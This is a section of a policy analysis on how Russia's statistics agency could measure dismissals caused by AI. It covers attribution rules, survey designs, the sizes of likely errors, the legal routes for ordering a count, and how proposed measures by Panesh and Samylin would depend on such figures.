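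## What a Russian count would need and what it could be used for

To test Vostretsov's claim, Rosstat would first need a rule for deciding which job losses AI caused. Different rules can give very different totals for the same dismissals.

### Which job losses to count

Suppose a firm with 40 support staff installs a chatbot, loses a large client and dismisses 20 people. It would have dismissed 12 because of the chatbot alone and 14 because of the lost client alone. Six of the 20 would therefore have kept their jobs if the firm had not installed the chatbot. Eight would have kept theirs if the client had stayed, and the other six would have lost theirs after either event alone.

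| Rule | People counted |
|---|---|
| AI was the only cause of the cuts | 0 |
| AI was the main cause of the cuts | 0 |
| The dismissal would not have happened without AI | 6 |
| AI alone would have been enough | 12 |
| AI was one cause of the cuts | 20 |

Counting the jobs that firms would have kept without AI is the best way to measure its effect, but this figure is the hardest to obtain because firms don't record what they would have done otherwise. Asking whether AI was one of the causes of a dismissal is much easier, though it also counts people who would have lost their jobs anyway. Counting only dismissals caused solely by AI would miss almost all cases, since most employers that automate also want to save money. Rosstat could ask firms whether AI contributed to their cuts and, if so, roughly how many of the jobs they would have kept without it.

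Rosstat would also need a definition of AI. The framework AI law of 2026 contains one, according to Kommersant, but the law's binding requirements cover only models with at least a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), as Парламентская газета reported. A bookkeeper can lose a job to a much smaller program that reads invoices, and the employer may not know how many parameters it has. Rosstat could use the law's definition without the parameter threshold.

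Some employers may not have adopted AI even though their staff use it. In a summer 2026 survey of Muscovites by the job site Avito Rabota, 72% said they used AI tools, and 24% of those users said they used them mostly for work, according to the news agency Moskva. If five analysts start drafting their reports with a chatbot, their manager may notice that four could now do the work without knowing that the chatbot is the reason.

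AI takes over tasks, while employers cut whole posts. In June, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva, Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov said that AI could take over 7.5% of work functions, but stressed that he did not mean job cuts. A month earlier, his ministry's research institute had said that 7.5% of workers could lose their jobs.

If 40 bookkeepers each hand 7.5% of their work to AI, the firm saves the working time of three people. It may then cut three posts or give all 40 bookkeepers more to do. If it cuts three posts, no one can say which bookkeepers AI replaced, because it took over the same share of everyone's work. Rosstat should therefore ask how many posts the firm cut, not whose work AI took over.

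Rosstat would still have to decide which ways of leaving to count. For the earlier firm that cut 100 support posts, the count could range from 15, if it covered only staff reductions, to 100, if it covered every way of leaving, including attrition. A termination by agreement of the parties should count if the employer proposed it because AI had made the post unnecessary, and Rosstat could ask who proposed it. Resignations under pressure should count too, although employers are unlikely to report them. Attrition should have a separate figure because it involves no dismissal.

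### Who could supply the answer

The employer knows best why it cut a post, but the person who fills in the form may not know. In a large company, a personnel clerk could be reporting a decision whose reasons the board never wrote down. Employers might also deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity, or exaggerate it to look modern.

Workers are the best source on pressure to resign, but they know less about the employer's plans. Some may also find it easier to blame software than their own performance. If AI-caused dismissal brought extra benefits, workers would have a financial reason to report it. Russian law lets citizens decline statistical surveys, so people who feel wronged might answer more often than others.

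A survey of workers would also have to be very large. If AI caused 50,000 dismissals a year, about one worker in 1,500 would be affected. A random sample of 100,000 workers would include about 67 who had been dismissed because of AI. Rosstat could then estimate the total to within about 12,000, but could not produce useful figures for each occupation or region.

Unions hear about disputes that never reach a court. But many workplaces have no union, and both SOTSPROF and the FNPR have an interest in a high figure. Their reports would be more useful for finding cases to investigate than for estimating a total.

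The employment service receives layoff notices and meets people who register as unemployed. It knows the reason for a layoff only if the employer or worker explains it, and it may never meet an accountant who signs an agreement to leave and finds another job within a month. It may also be reluctant to publish a high figure, because the Labour Ministry has been presenting AI as a remedy for labour shortages.

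Rosstat could ask both the employer and the worker why the worker left. Neither answer would be conclusive, but comparing them would reveal disagreements. If employers reported 100 voluntary resignations and 30 of those workers said they were pressured to leave because of AI, Rosstat would at least know that the employers' figures needed checking.

### Where Rosstat could ask

The simplest change would be to add a column to form P-4 (NZ), the quarterly return on hirings and departures. Rosstat would get regular figures for every region without creating another survey. But small businesses do not file the form, it has no breakdown by occupation, and the answers would come only from employers.

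A box on layoff notices would be more useful for retraining, because the notices arrive before workers lose their jobs and may list their occupations. It would miss people who resigned or left by agreement. In New York, no employer ticked a similar box in its first year.

A sample survey would allow more questions. Rosstat could ask how many people a firm had dismissed, how many it had persuaded to leave, how many it had hired to work with AI and how many posts it had left empty. The Labour Research Institute's survey of companies that use AI shows that such a survey is feasible in Russia, although its published results concerned the risk of replacement.

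Finding enough firms that use AI is difficult. The institute put their share at 5% to 6%, so a random sample of 5,000 companies would include about 275. AI use was most common in wholesale trade, at 13.3%, followed by education at 12% and IT at 11%, according to Vyzhutovich. Rosstat could sample more firms from these industries and give each one less weight in the national estimate.

Rosstat could also link firms' AI use to the staffing returns they already file, which would not require anyone to admit why a worker left. It already has each large employer's quarterly numbers of resignations, departures by mutual agreement and staff reductions. It would need to add only whether the employer uses AI and when it started.

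For example, Rosstat could compare 500 firms that had recently adopted AI with 500 similar firms that had not. If resignations rose from 5% of staff a quarter to 7% in the first group but stayed at 5% in the second, disguised dismissals would be one plausible explanation, though some people might have left because they expected cuts. Rosstat could then survey workers who had left those firms to find out why.

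Linking would be the best test of Vostretsov's claim, because it could reveal signs of concealment without relying on the employers who would be doing it. It would still need a correction like the one Larisa Smirnykh of HSE used, and it would estimate AI's effect across a group of firms without identifying which workers AI had displaced. The extra column that Vostretsov's request most naturally suggests would be easier to introduce but would provide much weaker evidence.

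### How wrong the count could be

A new column would produce two kinds of error. Employers would fail to report some AI-caused cuts, and they would blame AI for some cuts that had other causes. If N cuts are truly due to AI and M are not, and employers report a share s of the first group and wrongly label a share f of the second, then:

Count = sN + fM

Russian employers reported 107,600 staff reductions in 2025. Suppose AI caused 5% of them, or 5,380. If employers admit 30% of the AI-caused cuts, they report 1,614 correctly. If they also wrongly blame AI for 2% of the other 102,220, they add 2,044. The published count would be about 3,660, and more than half of the people in it would not have lost their jobs to AI.

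A small rate of false labelling has a large effect because cuts with other causes far outnumber cuts caused by AI. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | True number | Published count | Wrongly labelled share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,380 | 3,660 | 56% |
| AI causes twice as many of the cuts | 10,760 | 5,160 | 38% |
| Employers admit 60% instead of 30% | 5,380 | 5,270 | 39% |
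| Employers wrongly blame AI for 3.7% instead of 2% | 5,380 | 5,400 | 70% |

A rise from 3,660 to about 5,200 could mean that AI was displacing twice as many people, or only that employers had become more honest. A count of 5,400 would be almost exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. A ministry that used that count to choose retraining courses would be basing its choice mostly on the wrong people.

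Rosstat could correct the count if it knew how often employers made each mistake. With C for the published count and T for all staff reductions, the formula becomes:

N = (C − fT) / (s − f)

With the original assumptions, this gives the true 5,380. But if Rosstat thought f was 1% when it was really 2%, it would estimate 8,900. If it thought f was 3%, it would estimate 1,600. To measure f to within half a percentage point, auditors would have to examine about 3,000 cuts that AI had not caused. Even then, and even if s were known exactly, the estimate could range from about 3,500 to 7,200.

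Counting every kind of departure would include resignations and departures by agreement, but it would also create many more opportunities for error. About 2.4 million people left the organisations covered by Rosstat's figures in the fourth quarter of 2025. If employers wrongly blamed AI for one in a thousand of those departures, the count would include about 2,400 false cases. By comparison, 5% of that quarter's staff reductions is about 1,600.

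### Who could order the count

Vostretsov addressed his demand to deputies, but they cannot simply instruct Rosstat to start counting. Under Federal Law 282-FZ, the 2007 law on official statistics, Rosstat follows a federal plan of statistical work that sets out what it must produce, how often and in what detail. The government approves the plan and can amend it on Rosstat's proposal, while Rosstat approves the forms used to collect the data.

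Deputies could ask the government to change the plan. They could also pass a separate federal law, because the statistics law allows other federal laws to set different rules for forms and survey methods. A separate law would take longer, since the upper house and the president would also have to approve it, but it would bind the government.

Deputies could model a law on AI-caused dismissals on Russia's census law, which requires a sample survey of at least 5% of the population within five years after each census and lets the government set the dates. The new law could require a survey every year and leave the questions to Rosstat.

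Asking the government may be easier because it has already promised to expand official statistics. In May 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved a strategy for Rosstat up to 2030. It includes identifying what information users need and adding new indicators, according to AK&M's *Mikhail Mishustin approved the strategy for the development of the state statistics* (2026). That gives unions a reason to submit their request now, though it would have to compete with requests for other new indicators.

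Adding a box to layoff notices would probably require a change to the employment rules instead. The statistics law lets Rosstat use administrative data, which is information that agencies collect in their other work. The Labour Ministry could therefore change the notices, and Rosstat could publish totals from them.

#### The framework AI law

The framework AI law would not help. The Duma passed it on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Vesti.ru. President Vladimir Putin then signed it, and the government published it on 26 July. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 March 2027.

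The law covers the development and use of large AI models. It distinguishes "sovereign" models, which may contain only Russian components, from "national" ones, which may include open foreign components. Both must comply with Russian law and with what the state calls traditional spiritual and moral values, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The law also divides responsibility for AI among state bodies. Under it, training Russian models on publicly available material does not infringe copyright.

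It contains no rules on employment, so it does not require companies to report job losses or Rosstat to count them. Deputies could amend it, but a law about large models would be an odd place for a count that should also include dismissals caused by small ones. At the round table on 30 November, Eleonora Kavshar said her committee wanted to work proactively and develop regulation as well as measure AI's influence. That leaves room for a separate law, though she did not promise one.

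#### Penalties for false returns

Organisations must answer Rosstat's compulsory surveys free of charge, although small and medium-sized businesses have a simplified procedure. The government sets the conditions for compulsory reporting, currently through Decree 620 of 2008.

The penalties for missing, late or false returns are modest. Under Article 13.19 of the Code of Administrative Offences, as amended in December 2023, a company faces a fine of 20,000 to 70,000 roubles for a first offence and 100,000 to 150,000 for a repeat. The official responsible faces a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 roubles for a first offence and 30,000 to 50,000 for a repeat. The maximum fine for a company's first offence is less than one month's pay for the support agent in the earlier example.

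In the Siberian republic of Buryatia, officials opened 147 cases under the article in 2023 and imposed 87 fines totalling 1.81 million roubles, or about 20,800 each, according to Rosstat's *Сведения об административных правонарушениях по статье 13.19 КоАП РФ*. They collected 1.41 million. The totals combine missing, late and false returns.

Rosstat can easily prove that a form arrived late, but to prove that an employer gave a false reason for a dismissal, it would have to show why managers really cut the post. Higher fines would do little to make that easier and might encourage employers to leave the AI column empty whenever they were unsure.

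Confidentiality may do more to encourage honest answers. The statistics law bars Rosstat from giving a company's return to other agencies for purposes such as inspections, and bars those agencies from demanding it. From January 2027, agencies can use a return for their own work if the company consents. Any wider use would require an amendment to the statistics law.

The law also entitles parliament and union associations to official statistics free of charge. SOTSPROF and the FNPR would therefore receive the totals but not the names of the companies behind them. However, they could not rely on getting the totals every year, because since 2023 the government has been able to suspend publication of particular statistics by amending the federal plan.

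### What officials could do with the figures

The government already makes plans about AI and jobs without counting dismissals. The Labour Ministry and Sberbank used foreign research and data on 900 occupational groups to estimate that the economy might need 10% fewer workers, according to Ferra.ru. A count would let officials check such forecasts. If researchers class accountants as highly replaceable but few accountants lose their jobs over the next three years, the ministry should trust the method less and spend its retraining money elsewhere.

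If layoff notices for bookkeepers in a region rise from 40 a month to 120, the local employment centre can start preparing to help them before it knows the cause. But the cause affects what help it should offer. Bookkeepers laid off in a recession may find similar work when firms start hiring again, whereas if AI has taken over much of bookkeeping, many will need a different occupation. The centre could telephone 30 of the employers to ask why they are cutting jobs, which would be quicker than waiting for a national statistic.

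Some politicians have proposed measures that would depend on knowing AI's role in each company. Kaplan Panesh, then deputy chair of the Duma's budget committee and a member of the nationalist party LDPR, set out the most detailed package on 4 June 2026. He told the news site Life.ru that lawyers were discussing how to document job cuts caused by automation. This fits Vostretsov's complaint, but the lawyers may only have been advising firms on the correct procedure.

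Panesh proposed that a company should be able to replace no more than 10% of its staff with AI in a year. Businesses with up to 15 workers could exceed this limit if they provided extra guarantees of retraining. The regional news site Regions.ru listed the other measures:

- A public register would name companies that adopt AI and shed more than 5% of their staff in a year. They would have to report how many people they had retrained and placed in jobs.
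- An employer could dismiss a worker because of AI only after retraining the worker and offering every suitable vacancy. If AI had fully automated the post, the worker would still be entitled to training and a new job at the employer's expense.
- Companies could get a reduction in profit tax of 1% to 2% if they retrained at least 70% of the workers they had planned to replace.

The cap would still allow large cuts over several years. A company with 1,000 staff could replace 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and about 410 in total over five years. Smirnykh found that large companies adopting AI reduced their staff by about 2% in a year, so the average company in her study would have stayed well below both the cap and the 5% threshold for the register. But her data are from 2022 and 2023, and some firms cut far more than the average.

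Enforcing the cap would be harder. If the firm that cut 100 support posts had 800 staff, AI removed 12.5% of its posts, which should put it over the limit. But it recorded only 15 staff reductions, less than 2% of its workforce. An inspector who looked only at those would find no violation and no reason to put the firm on the register. The inspector would also have to examine agreements, resignations and unfilled posts, and decide how many were due to AI.

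Inspectors could not use Rosstat's count to enforce the cap, because they would need figures for each company and the statistics law keeps those confidential. The state would have to collect separate reports. Like the proposed ban on AI dismissals, the cap would discourage companies from admitting AI's role, which would lower s in the formula.

The tax reduction could instead encourage false reporting. A company that never intended to dismiss anyone could say it had planned to replace 100 people, then put 70 of them through a short course and claim the reduction. If Panesh meant percentage points, a company with a taxable profit of 1 billion roubles would save 10 to 20 million. The tax office would have to check whether the company had ever planned the dismissals.

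A proposal by Yaroslav Samylin, a deputy from the party New People, would need much less information. On 20 June he called for a state programme to retrain workers approaching pension age when employers automate jobs or adopt AI, Izvestia reported. The programme is also meant to reduce the burden on employers, whereas Panesh would make them pay for much of the retraining.

Officials would need to establish AI's role only if the state limited Samylin's programme to people whose jobs AI had affected. The state could instead admit anyone near pension age whose employer had abolished their post. This would cost more, because most of those people would have lost their jobs for other reasons. But a 58-year-old clerk whose employer went bankrupt may need retraining just as much as one replaced by a chatbot, and officials would not have to investigate why each person lost their job.

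| Measure | What officials would need to know | Would a national count be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Panesh's 10% cap | How many people AI replaced at each company | No |
| Panesh's public register | How many people each company shed, and whether it had adopted AI | No |
| Retraining before an AI-caused dismissal | Why the employer is cutting a particular post | No |
| Panesh's tax reduction | How many people the company planned to replace and how many it retrained | No |
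| Samylin's programme, open to all redundant workers near pension age | The worker's age and proof that the post is going | Not needed |
| Choosing and funding retraining courses | Which occupations are shrinking and roughly why | Only with figures by occupation |
| Deciding whether AI needs new labour laws | Roughly how many people it displaces and whether they find work | Partly |

A national count would be most useful before deputies decide whether to regulate. Even a rough estimate could help them judge whether AI is displacing 5,000 people a year or 100,000. If they introduced a cap first, employers would report less honestly, making it harder to learn whether the cap had been necessary.

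### Objections to counting

Employers could object to the extra paperwork, and the statistics law lists reducing the burden on respondents among its principles. If 100,000 organisations each spent ten minutes a quarter answering a new question, they would spend about 67,000 hours a year in total, the work of about 34 full-time employees, and most would report zero. An annual half-hour survey of 5,000 companies would take 2,500 hours and could provide better information. The burden is therefore a good reason to use a sample, but it doesn't justify leaving AI's effects unmeasured.

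False precision is a more serious problem. Readers could easily take an official figure of 3,658 to mean that Rosstat had identified 3,658 people displaced by AI. Regional figures would be even more misleading. Employers in Ivanovo region reported about 70 staff reductions in the fourth quarter of 2025. Under the same assumptions, the region's count would be about two, and one of those would probably be wrong.

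Rosstat could partly address this by publishing a national range and no regional figures. Whether a poor figure is better than none depends on how people use it. A count of 3,660 would be about 0.005% of Russian employment. Officials who expect no mass job cuts could cite it as proof that they were right, when it might only show that employers had not admitted AI's role. That could leave unions with a weaker case than they have now.

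Several officials have also argued that Russia needs AI because it has too few workers. Парламентская газета reported in July that Mikhail Kirsanov, head of the Labour Ministry's employment department, said the ministry expected automation to reduce the shortage and was already providing free retraining. In September, the same newspaper reported, Svetlana Bessarab, a member of the Duma's labour committee, said that AI and robots would help make up for Russia's demographic decline and that people would keep doing creative work. On this view, a statistic about dismissals might draw attention to a minor drawback of a technology the country badly needs.

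AI may well ease the shortage overall, but an employer that needs welders may not have a job that suits a 55-year-old accountant, especially if the work is in another region or pays less. If Kirsanov and Bessarab are right, most people who lose their jobs to AI should find comparable work quickly. Rosstat could test this by asking a sample of them, six months after they lost their jobs, whether they were working, in what occupation and at what pay.
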